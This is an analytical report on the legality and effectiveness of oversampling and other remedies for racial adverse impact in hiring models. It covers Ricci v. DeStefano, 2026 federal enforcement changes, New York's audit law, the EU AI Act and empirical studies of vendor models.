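The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful to adjust test scores, set different cut-offs or otherwise alter test results by group. Public employment offices had been converting scores on an aptitude test into percentiles within each racial group, so a Black and a White applicant with the same raw score received different results. The ban rules out any remedy that uses an applicant's group membership in scoring.

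Oversampling uses race only in the training data, and the finished model applies one formula to everyone. Hickman and colleagues treat this as lawful because the model can be used without knowing an applicant's race. They report that scholars agree employers may use protected information while developing a test, and that in 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, recommended adjusting models to reduce adverse impact.

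When they wrote, no court had ruled on either point. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion on disparate impact, which cites Supreme Court decisions up to that month, also mentions no case about training data. The legality of oversampling therefore has to be argued by analogy, mostly with a dispute about a firefighters' exam.

### Ricci v. DeStefano

New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters written and oral exams for promotion in 2003. White candidates did better than Black and Hispanic ones, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Firefighters who had done well sued for disparate treatment, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for them.

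The Court held that an employer may take such a race-based step only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Beyond a gap in pass rates, the city would have needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap.

The majority also wrote that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity regardless of race. Defenders of using race in test design rely on that passage. Hickman and colleagues conclude that employers should make fairness changes before they use a system on real applicants, because courts treat later changes made to avoid adverse impact as disparate treatment.

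For a hiring model, the timing could work out in three ways:

- An employer resamples the records of past applicants, tests the model on held-back records and then adopts it. This looks like designing a test, since no applicant has yet received a result that the employer could take away.
- An employer scores this month's applicants, sees that few Black applicants passed, retrains on oversampled data and scores the same people again. This is close to what New Haven did, because identifiable people who had passed would lose their places.
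- An employer retrains between two intakes because the gap has grown. Earlier applicants keep their results, but the employer has changed the test after seeing who did well on it. *Ricci* does not clearly settle this case, although Hickman and colleagues recommend monitoring group differences and retraining if they grow.

Even in the first case the analogy is imperfect. A test designer who wants a smaller gap usually changes the questions. Oversampling keeps the questions but changes how much each answer counts, by giving people of a particular race extra influence in training. An opponent could say that this resembles the score adjustment banned in 1991 more than it resembles writing a better exam. A defender could reply that the 1991 ban concerns results that differ according to the applicant's own group, and that a White applicant who gives the favoured answers gets the same credit as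 a Black one.

### The argument that resampling is itself discrimination

The most forceful official statement of the opposing view is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which writes legal opinions for the executive branch. The opinion says that even a step that is neutral on its face is intentional discrimination against the group that is "balanced down" if the step's purpose is to alter racial balance.

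The lawyers did not discuss hiring models, but their principle would easily cover oversampling. The developer chooses an impact ratio and copies records by race until the data reach it, so a racial purpose is hard to deny. In the hiring study, parity training moved about five places per 1,000 applicants from White to non-White applicants. On the lawyers' view, the White applicants who lost those places have a disparate-treatment claim, however small the number.

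Training ratios above 1 would be harder to defend than parity. An employer that equalises pass rates in the training data can say it is removing a gap its recruiters may have caused. An employer that sets the ratio at 1.4 has to explain why the data should favour minority applicants, and if the reason is that the model barely changes otherwise, that reason is about racial balance. The Office of Legal Counsel calls adjusting a workforce until it reaches a racial target the hallmark of a quota. It was describing the EEOC's old guidelines on affirmative action, but opponents of resampling could use the same phrase.

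This broad principle has weaker support than the opinion's tone suggests. The lawyers support it with a 2026 case about government decisions and a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a school's admissions policy. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds governments but not private employers, although Title VII binds both. The lawyers also acknowledge in a footnote that the holding in *Ricci* concerned the lack of a strong basis in evidence. And if every race-conscious purpose made a neutral step unlawful, it is hard to see what would remain of the Court's assurance about designing a fair test.

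The opinion could also weaken the case for oversampling indirectly, because the strong-basis defence depends on how easily an employer can lose a disparate-impact suit. Under Title VII, the applicant first shows that a particular practice causes the gap. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that tests are job-related and would accept any reasonable business purpose. If courts agreed, employers would rarely have strong evidence that they would lose such a suit, so they could rarely use this defence for a race-conscious change.

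The search for an equally effective alternative also matters for employers who decline to oversample. Hickman and colleagues warn that an employer could face liability if it considered a model with less adverse impact and rejected it. In their earlier data, the best model lost accuracy at a training ratio of 1.4, so an employer could argue that the oversampled version was not equally effective. The best interview model lost no accuracy at parity and its impact ratio rose slightly, so an applicant could argue that the employer refused an improvement that did not reduce accuracy. The Office of Legal Counsel would side with the employer wherever the alternative's cost or effectiveness was reasonably debatable, which is probably the case for a method whose legal status is untested.

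The lawyers also argue that disparate-impact law protects majority groups as fully as minorities. If so, an employer whose model selected White applicants at less than four-fifths of another group's rate would face the same claim. None of the average results in the hiring study came near that, but some of the sampling methods in the Dundalk experiments reversed the gap, so an employer that tries strong resampling should check for a reversal.

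### Federal enforcement in December 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. Its stated aim is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory from their civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The Justice Department says the June 2026 opinion helps carry out the order.

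| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Executive Order 14281 |
| 9 June 2026 | Office of Legal Counsel opinion calling the EEOC's reading of disparate impact unconstitutional |
| 6 July 2026 | Withdrawal of the EEOC's 1979 affirmative action guidelines takes effect |
| 31 July 2026 | References to the Uniform Guidelines disappear from the federal government's own hiring rules |
| November 2026 | EEOC's projected date for a final rule rescinding its part of the Uniform Guidelines |
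| January 2027 | Projected effective date of that rule |

None of these steps changes Title VII. The 1991 Act wrote disparate impact into the statute, and only Congress or the courts can remove it. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes how the EEOC has stopped investigating on the basis of disparate impact. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected, citing inherent biases in the AI tools that employers increasingly use. But the June opinion does not have the force of law, so rejected applicants can still sue, and states can still enforce their own rules.

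The EEOC's regulatory agenda, described in National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), gives projected dates for rescinding the Uniform Guidelines, though agencies often miss such dates. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC had sent the rescission to the White House for review by October. Even if the EEOC kept to its timetable, the Guidelines would stay in effect until January 2027. The EEOC has said that its rescission would not affect how other agencies apply them. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity.

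If the Uniform Guidelines were rescinded, an employer would still have to defend a gap in selection rates in court, but there would be no agreed method for showing that its test is job-related. Courts may keep using the Guidelines' principles because they draw on decades of research and Supreme Court decisions. The federal government's change to its own hiring rules has little practical effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

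The withdrawal of the 1979 affirmative action guidelines matters more for oversampling. Those guidelines authorised race-conscious steps against actual or likely adverse impact, and employers could cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that this defence is no longer available. Federal agencies are now more likely to object to a race-conscious remedy than to the adverse impact it was meant to reduce, while private plaintiffs can sue over either.

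### New York City and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates automated hiring tools directly. An employer that uses one for jobs in the city must have it audited every year and publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates average scores or selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, then uses them to calculate impact ratios. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which can come from actual applicants or from a test set.

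The law sets no pass mark and does not require employers to act on a bad result. It also does not require a check on validity or on the training data, so an employer could report a better ratio after oversampling without disclosing how many qualified applicants the model now misses. Compliance is hard to observe because employers have discretion over whether their tools fall within the law's scope.

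The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the training data of systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, which it classes as high-risk. Developers must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, examine it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct any they find. The Act as adopted applies these duties from 2 August 2026, the date given in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Employers should therefore take the date from the Act's current consolidated text, not from older guidance.

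EU privacy law restricts the processing of especially sensitive data, including the ethnic origin data needed for resampling by ethnicity. Article 10(5) of the AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, but only where it is strictly necessary. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also protect the records, limit who sees them, keep them from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and document why it needed them. Sex and age do not count as especially sensitive data, so resampling by either does not need this exception.

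The exception permits the use of the data but not unequal treatment. EU law bans direct and indirect discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. A developer that equalises pass rates can naturally argue that it is correcting bias, but that argument is harder to make if the developer reverses the gap between groups.

### Testing one job at a time

Whichever rules apply, judging a resampled model means comparing its selections, and the US method asks two things about each job. The gap is practically significant if the impact ratio is below 0.80. It is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The usual test statistic is

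z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection ratios, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection ratio for both groups together. A z of at least 1.96 means that, if the groups really had equal chances, a gap this large in either direction would occur at most 5% of the time.

| Job | Selection ratios | Impact ratio | z | Below 0.80? | Statistically significant? |
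|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 White and 30 Black applicants | 0.60 and 0.47 | 0.78 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 White and 10,000 Black applicants | 0.50 and 0.48 | 0.96 | 2.8 | No | Yes |
| White and Black applicants in the service-industry pool | 0.60 and 0.46 | 0.77 | 5.6 | Yes | Yes |

Only the third job shows adverse impact on both tests. In the first job, the ratio would rise to 0.89 if two more Black applicants had passed. The second job has a real gap, but few people would call it substantial.

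Small groups need particular care because their pass rates vary more by chance. If a group of 50 applicants has the same 49% chance of passing as everyone else, its pass rate will still fall below four-fifths of the overall rate about 8% of the time. Fifty people is 2% of the service-industry pool, and New York's auditors may leave out only groups smaller than 2%.

Whether an oversampled model's results count as adverse impact can also depend on the number of applicants. The best interview model in the hiring study had a non-White/White ratio of 0.786 at a training ratio of 1.4. If 1,000 people apply and half pass, z is about 3.8 and the gap counts as adverse impact. With the same ratio and pass rate but fewer than about 270 applicants, z falls below 1.96 and the gap does not count. An employer comparing models before and after oversampling should therefore use the same applicants for both,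 because a smaller sample can make a gap statistically insignificant without reducing it.

Testing each job separately matters because pooling can hide gaps. Suppose that 500 White and 500 Black applicants apply for each of two jobs. In the first, 60% of White and 42% of Black applicants pass, for an impact ratio of 0.70. In the second, 50% of White and 55% of Black applicants pass. Across both jobs, 55% of White and 48.5% of Black applicants pass, for a pooled ratio of 0.88. That is above the four-fifths threshold, but the second job's results do not help the Black applicants rejected from the first.

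### One vendor's models before and after release

The vendor pymetrics provides the best public example of how a model can pass one kind of test and fail another. Applicants play short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a model compares their play with that of an employer's current staff. Pymetrics had a stated policy of releasing only models that met the four-fifths rule.

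*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) examined that policy with access to the source code and data. For each job, pymetrics trained on game data from about 50 to 100 high-performing employees and a comparison sample from its database. It then searched for the set of game features that best combined prediction with a small gap between groups. It measured the gap on a separate test group, typically more than 10,000 past players with equal numbers from each protected group. Pymetrics released a model only if its impact ratio was at least 0.80 at both the 50th and 70th percentile cut-offs.

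The auditors found that the software did what the company had promised, with reasonable safeguards against mistakes and tampering. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, which also funded the work, although the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. Wilson and colleagues deliberately limited the audit to the tests before release and did not examine how the models treated actual applicants.

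*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* supplies that missing part. Its researchers obtained records of about 4.2 million applications, which 3.4 million people had made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. They counted a model score of 0.5 or more as a recommendation. The pooled results look reassuring:

| Group | Share of applications recommended | Impact ratio, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact, before correction | After correction |
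|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | (reference) | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

The results change when positions are examined one by one. The researchers tested every position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race, comparing each group with the group that had the highest selection ratio for that position. With hundreds of tests, some gaps will look significant by chance. The last column therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that on average no more than 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms. The correction cuts the number of positions flagged as adversely affecting Black applicants from 136 to 82. The uncorrected figure may still matter legally, because an agency or a plaintiff can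 focus on a single position.

The 82 positions received 25.9% of the applications Black applicants submitted, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320. Grouping positions by occupation hid most of these disparities. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group in which any group's ratio fell below 0.80, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

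The audit and the later study do not contradict each other, because they tested different things. The company's test group was an artificially balanced sample of past players, and applicants for a particular job may differ from that sample in ways that affect their scores. The cut-offs also differed, and impact ratios depend on the cut-off. Some models in the later data may have come from an earlier or later version of the process than the one the auditors inspected. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributed.

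This vendor reduced gaps by choosing among sets of features and discarding models that failed. Neither paper describes copying or reweighting applicants by race, so the case does not test oversampling. It is still relevant because results in use can differ from those of a check before release. The impact ratios in the hiring study are also pre-release figures, and a later intake could produce lower or higher ones.

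The researchers think the 2026 figures undercount affected positions because about 60% of applicants did not report their race. Many applicants were outside the United States, and London was the most common city, so some of the positions flagged under US standards may not fall under US law. The researchers also had no measure of the models' validity. Adverse impact is enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't show that an employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to show that the model is job-related.

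A job-by-job test can also miss harm that builds up across jobs. Among applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than if the decisions had been independent. The researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants against 495 of its models, and each applicant would have received at least 52 recommendations. But an applicant choosing among positions that similar people had applied to would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

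## Other ways to reduce adverse impact, compared with resampling

Pymetrics narrowed its gaps without duplicating applicants' records, and employers have several other remedies that do not change the training labels. They differ in how much they raise the impact ratio, how much they reduce validity, and whether the employer must know each applicant's race or sex when scoring them. In US hiring, a remedy that requires this information is ruled out, whatever its effect on the impact ratio or validity.

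### Separate cut-offs and separate models

Setting a separate cut-off for each group can bring the impact ratio to 1 without changing the order within any group. A milder method, reject option classification, changes only uncertain cases near the cut-off, turning some fails into passes for one group and some passes into fails for the other. An employer could also fit a separate model for each group, which helps if the same answer predicts different things in different groups.

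In their 2024 review, Hickman and colleagues accept that separate models can improve validity and reduce adverse impact, but they set all these methods aside for hiring because each one treats applicants differently by race. Some legal scholars think separate models could be lawful, but Hickman and colleagues strongly disagree. Rescaling the predictors so that every group has the same average has the same problem, because the employer would have to rescale each new applicant's data using that applicant's race.

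Versions of these methods that ignore race do little to reduce adverse impact. In score banding, for instance, the employer treats all scores within a certain range as ties, which reliably reduces adverse impact only if the employer then uses race to break the ties.

### Deleting predictors that widen the gap

In *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, Rottman, Gardner and colleagues tested two remedies that use group membership only while the developer builds the model. Their data came from 32,989 people who applied for teaching jobs at one US organisation and answered four questions on video. The organisation had performance ratings for the 13,518 it hired. They turned the transcript of each applicant's answers into 16,285 predictors. Of these, 15,517 recorded whether the applicant used a particular word, and 768 came from RoBERTa, a neural network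 for processing text. They trained their models on 70% of the applicants and tested them on the rest.

The starting model, a ridge regression, had a validity of 0.556, far above the 0.16 to 0.25 for the survey in the service-industry pool. On average, Black applicants scored 0.62 standard deviations below White applicants, and applicants aged 40 or over scored 0.52 below younger ones. Both gaps were wider than those in the performance ratings (0.44 and 0.33).

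The first remedy deletes predictors in rounds:

1. Fit the model on all the predictors and score everyone.
2. For ethnicity, sex and age, take the highest-scoring group as the reference and measure how far each other group falls below it.
3. For every predictor and every pair of groups, divide the amount the predictor adds to the gap by its influence on the model's scores.
4. Add up these ratios over the pairs, giving more weight to pairs with wider gaps.
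5. Delete the 100 predictors with the highest totals, refit the model and start again.

The researchers ran 40 rounds and so deleted 4,000 predictors, about a quarter of them.

Step 3 is meant to spare useful predictors, but it doesn't do so in a linear model. The predictor's coefficient appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancels, apart from its sign. This leaves only the difference between the two groups' averages on that predictor, in standard deviations. A powerful predictor and a nearly useless one therefore get the same total if the groups differ on them equally. In the paper's example, the program removes the most influential of the eight predictors shown by the time it has deleted 500 predictors.

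### Adding a penalty for group differences

The second remedy keeps every predictor and changes what the algorithm minimises:

total cost = sum of squared errors + α × sum of squared coefficients + β × sum over groups of (group's average score − overall average score)²

The first two terms are ordinary ridge regression. The third grows whenever a group's average score moves away from the overall average. The developer chooses β: zero gives the original model, and a higher value puts more pressure on the gaps. Rottman and colleagues penalised differences by ethnicity, sex and age all at once and tried values of β from 0 to 100. (A developer who copies the formula should check its scale. With errors summed over thousands of people, a β of 1 would hardly matter, so the researchers' code presumably multiplies the penalty by something like the number of applicants.)

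The error term needs performance ratings, which only hired applicants have, but the penalty term can also cover rejected applicants because it needs only scores and group membership. This is an advantage over oversampling, which needs a label for every record it copies.

The table compares the two remedies at settings that leave nearly the same Black–White gap. The paper reports gaps but not pass rates, so the impact ratios are estimates that assume both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

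| Model | Validity | Black–White gap | Impact ratio if 60% of White applicants pass | Impact ratio if 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.556 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 0.521 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 3,000 predictors deleted | 0.443 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Penalty, β = 3 | 0.501 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 4,000 predictors deleted | 0.418 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Penalty, β = 10 | 0.488 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

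For the same gap, the penalty kept 90% of the original validity, compared with 80% for deletion. At β = 1, the employer would meet the four-fifths rule at the lenient cut-off and lose 6% of the validity. The other gaps also shrank, and at β = 3 the Latinx, Asian and age gaps were below 0.1 and the gap between men and women was 0.02.

### Why the penalty did better

Deletion removes a predictor entirely, while a penalty can just reduce its weight. The influential predictor that was dropped early in the deletion run kept about two-fifths of its weight under a penalty of β = 10. Since a coefficient of zero amounts to deletion, the penalty method can choose from every model that deletion could produce and many more.

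Also, even after words are deleted, a model still fits better if it reproduces the group difference in ratings, so each refit finds new words that partly stand in for the deleted ones. Rottman and colleagues give the example of the phrase "my husband", which can become a useful predictor if men get lower ratings, simply because it reveals the speaker's sex. The penalty makes reproducing the difference count against the model during training.

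The third, less comfortable reason is that the penalty depends on the groups' average scores, so the algorithm can offset a word that widens the gap by rewarding another that narrows it. One predictor in the paper's illustration started with a small negative weight, so applicants with more of it scored slightly lower. Deletion removed it in the first round. Under the penalty, its weight became positive and grew to nearly four times its original size. Because the predictor was more common in the lower-scoring groups, applicants now gained from something that the ratings had counted slightly against them. Oversampling also works by rewarding predictors that are more common in those groups.

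Predictive bias grew, as expected from the proof by Zhang and colleagues. A single regression line overpredicted Black employees' performance by 0.13 standard deviations in the original model and by 0.38 at β = 3. A formula in the 2024 review gives nearly the same figure for β = 3. It estimates overprediction as roughly the performance gap minus validity times the score gap, or 0.44 − 0.50 × 0.13 = 0.375. If the score gap were closed completely, the overprediction would equal the whole performance gap. Deletion did no better, with an overprediction of 0.40 at 3,000 predictors.

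Whether that matters depends on the ratings, which came from a single question about perceived quality. If raters marked Black teachers down unfairly, part of the "overprediction" corrects their error, but the data can't show whether they did.

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the gains. All five researchers worked for HireVue, which has an interest in favorable findings about models that score interviews. They used software to infer race, sex and age from names and video stills, and it identified ethnicity correctly 87% of the time. Such errors mix the groups, so the true gaps were probably somewhat wider, both before and after. The researchers did publish code for both methods, and outsiders can request the predictors and ratings.

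### Pareto weighting of a few test scores

Employers that use a few test scores rather than thousands of words have had a similar tool since 2007, when De Corte and colleagues brought Pareto optimisation to personnel selection. A set of weights for the test scores is Pareto-optimal if no other set is better on one goal without being worse on another. The method finds a series of such sets, spaced evenly between the most valid set and the one with the smallest gap, and the employer picks one.

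Suppose an employer has a cognitive test with a validity of 0.40 and a Black–White gap of 0.80, and a structured interview with a validity of 0.35 and a gap of 0.25. Scores on the two correlate at 0.30. These figures are invented. The last column again assumes bell curves with 60% of White applicants passing.

| Weights (test : interview) | Validity | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
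| 1 : 0.78 (highest validity) | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 1 : 2 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 1 : 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Interview only | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.84 |

Using the test alone is clearly a mistake here, because the 1 : 4 mix has half the gap and slightly higher validity. The other four rows are defensible. Only the interview alone meets the four-fifths rule, but its validity is a quarter lower than the best available.

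The standard method handles two goals. Zhang and colleagues' article on oversampling also includes a third investigation, led by Song, that extends the method to three goals, such as validity, the group gap and cost, and offers an online tool for the calculation. Adding a third goal can change which options are Pareto-optimal. If the test costs $5 per applicant and the interview $60, the test alone is Pareto-optimal again because it is the cheapest option. Zhang and colleagues conclude that machine learning is unlikely to resolve adverse impact but may help with incremental improvements.

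Weights tuned on a small sample do worse on new applicants. The 2024 review puts the minimum at about 300 people for a comparison between two groups, and comparing more groups requires more people. Developers use race data only when choosing the weights.

### Predictors with smaller gaps

Reweighting can only use what the employer already measures. Campion, Campion and colleagues, in *Using Natural Language Processing to Increase Prediction and Reduce Subgroup Differences*, added a new measure to selection for the US Air Force's Officer Training School. Applicants submit a great deal of writing, including past duties, achievements and a statement of objectives. Boards of three senior officers read it all, but nobody had scored it systematically. The researchers used software that groups words and phrases into categories, then scored each of an applicant's text fields by the number of categories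 that appeared in it.

Among the 1,331 applicants for non-flying jobs, being White correlated 0.25 with the verbal ability score, a gap of about 0.55 standard deviations. For the 11 main text scores, the correlation ranged from −0.05 to 0.04, a gap of at most about 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. The text score for career achievements still correlated 0.26 with the boards' ratings, slightly higher than the verbal test did (0.20).

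Across all 1,828 applicants, text scores combined with test scores and numerical information such as grades predicted the boards' ratings about as well as one human rater predicts another (0.60). They also predicted performance in training beyond what the tests and the boards' ratings did. Campion and colleagues conclude that adding the text narrowed racial gaps compared with using tests and numerical information alone.

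I expect some of this to be fragile. Counting categories probably rewards long answers, and applicants can now have a language model write as much as they like. An employer would need to recheck the scores on recent applicants.

### Practice tests for everyone

Employers can also keep the test and help applicants prepare for it. *Using Practice Employment Tests in Recruitment and Selection to Equalize Preparation Opportunities* (Campion and Campion, 2025) studied a US government agency that put a retired version of its entrance test online. Anyone could take it for free in about an hour and see their estimated chance of passing the real one. Of the 18,408 people who took the real test between 2014 and 2018, 5,078 had taken the practice version first.

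| Group | Higher score among practice-takers (standard deviations) | Higher impact ratio among practice-takers | Extra people passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.16 | (reference) | |
| Asian | 0.22 | 0.07 | 46 |
| Hispanic | 0.28 | 0.10 | 50 |
| Black | 0.12 | 0.01 (not significant) | 14 |

The agency did not allow the researchers to publish the impact ratios themselves, so it isn't clear whether any group crossed 0.80.

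A gain of 0.10 for Hispanic applicants is as large as the best hiring model achieved for non-White applicants at a training impact ratio of 1.4, apparently with no loss of validity. But people chose for themselves whether to practise, and the practice score influenced who went on to apply. Of those who scored in the lowest tenth on the practice test, 4% took the real one, compared with 31% of those in the highest tenth. Some of the higher ratio may therefore come from weaker candidates staying away, which changes the ratio without leading to any additional hires. Campion and Campion found that practice-takers were no stronger than applicants in general on a questionnaire about traits such as motivation. That helps, but the questionnaire doesn't measure knowledge or writing skill. A firmer test would invite a random half of applicants to practise.

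Raising every group's pass rate also raises the impact ratio by itself, much as lowering the cut-off does. The researchers attribute most of their result to pass rates rising more for minority applicants than for White applicants, whose rate rose 6.6 points.

### How strong the case for oversampling is

The 2024 review by Hickman and colleagues covers 328 articles, but the only support it cites for recommending oversampling is the article containing their own oversampling experiment. The recommendation therefore carries less weight than the size of the review suggests.

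That experiment is also the best reason for caution. Oversampling to parity barely changed who was selected, and a remedy like that will barely change accuracy either, so a small loss of accuracy is a weak reason to recommend it. At a training ratio of 1.4, the best model gained 0.10 and lost the equivalent of about an eighth of its validity. The penalty on the teacher data gained an estimated 0.24 and lost the equivalent of a sixteenth.

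That comparison somewhat overstates the penalty's advantage. The teacher model started with a wider gap and had far more predictors to trade off against each other, and no one has tested both remedies on the same applicants. I still think the difference is too large for the data alone to explain. A penalty acts directly on the model's scores, whereas oversampling changes the labels without controlling how that affects the scores.

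The two can also work together. The review cites a study in which applying remedies in sequence, such as equalising the labels and then penalising the gap, worked better than using only one. Averaging the results of several remedies worked less well than using a single one. None of this evidence comes from hiring data, and the review recommends more research on high-stakes settings.

### Ready-made language models

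Some employers have a general-purpose language model rate applicants from written instructions. They have no training set to resample and no fitting formula to penalise, and almost none could afford to retrain the model. Hickman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that little was known about bias in such ratings, though early research suggested that instructions to value diversity could reduce it. I would not rely on that without a test. An employer can run several versions of the instructions on the same past applicants and compare impact ratios, with the same number of applicants passing under each version. It can also strip names from résumés first, as the review advises, and ask the model to rate separate qualities instead of giving one overall rating. An employer with outcome data can then weight those ratings like any other predictors, by the Pareto method or with a penalty.

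### Which remedy fits

- **A few test scores:** Pareto weighting, if the employer has several hundred people with outcome data.
- **Hundreds or thousands of predictors:** a penalty, if the developer can change the fitting formula. Most published work uses simple models on top of fixed text features, and there is little on penalising a language model while fine-tuning it.
- **Software that accepts data but not a new formula:** oversampling, or weights where the program takes them. This is where resampling is most useful.
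- **One or two predictors with a wide gap and no clear link to the job:** deletion, which is easy to explain to applicants and judges.
- **A valid test with a wide gap:** a practice version for everyone, and a search for additional predictors. Both take longer than retraining a model, but the employer doesn't need anyone's race to offer a practice test, only to check whether it worked.
- **No hiring records at all:** repeated testing of the instructions, with impact ratios by group, before the model rates a real applicant.
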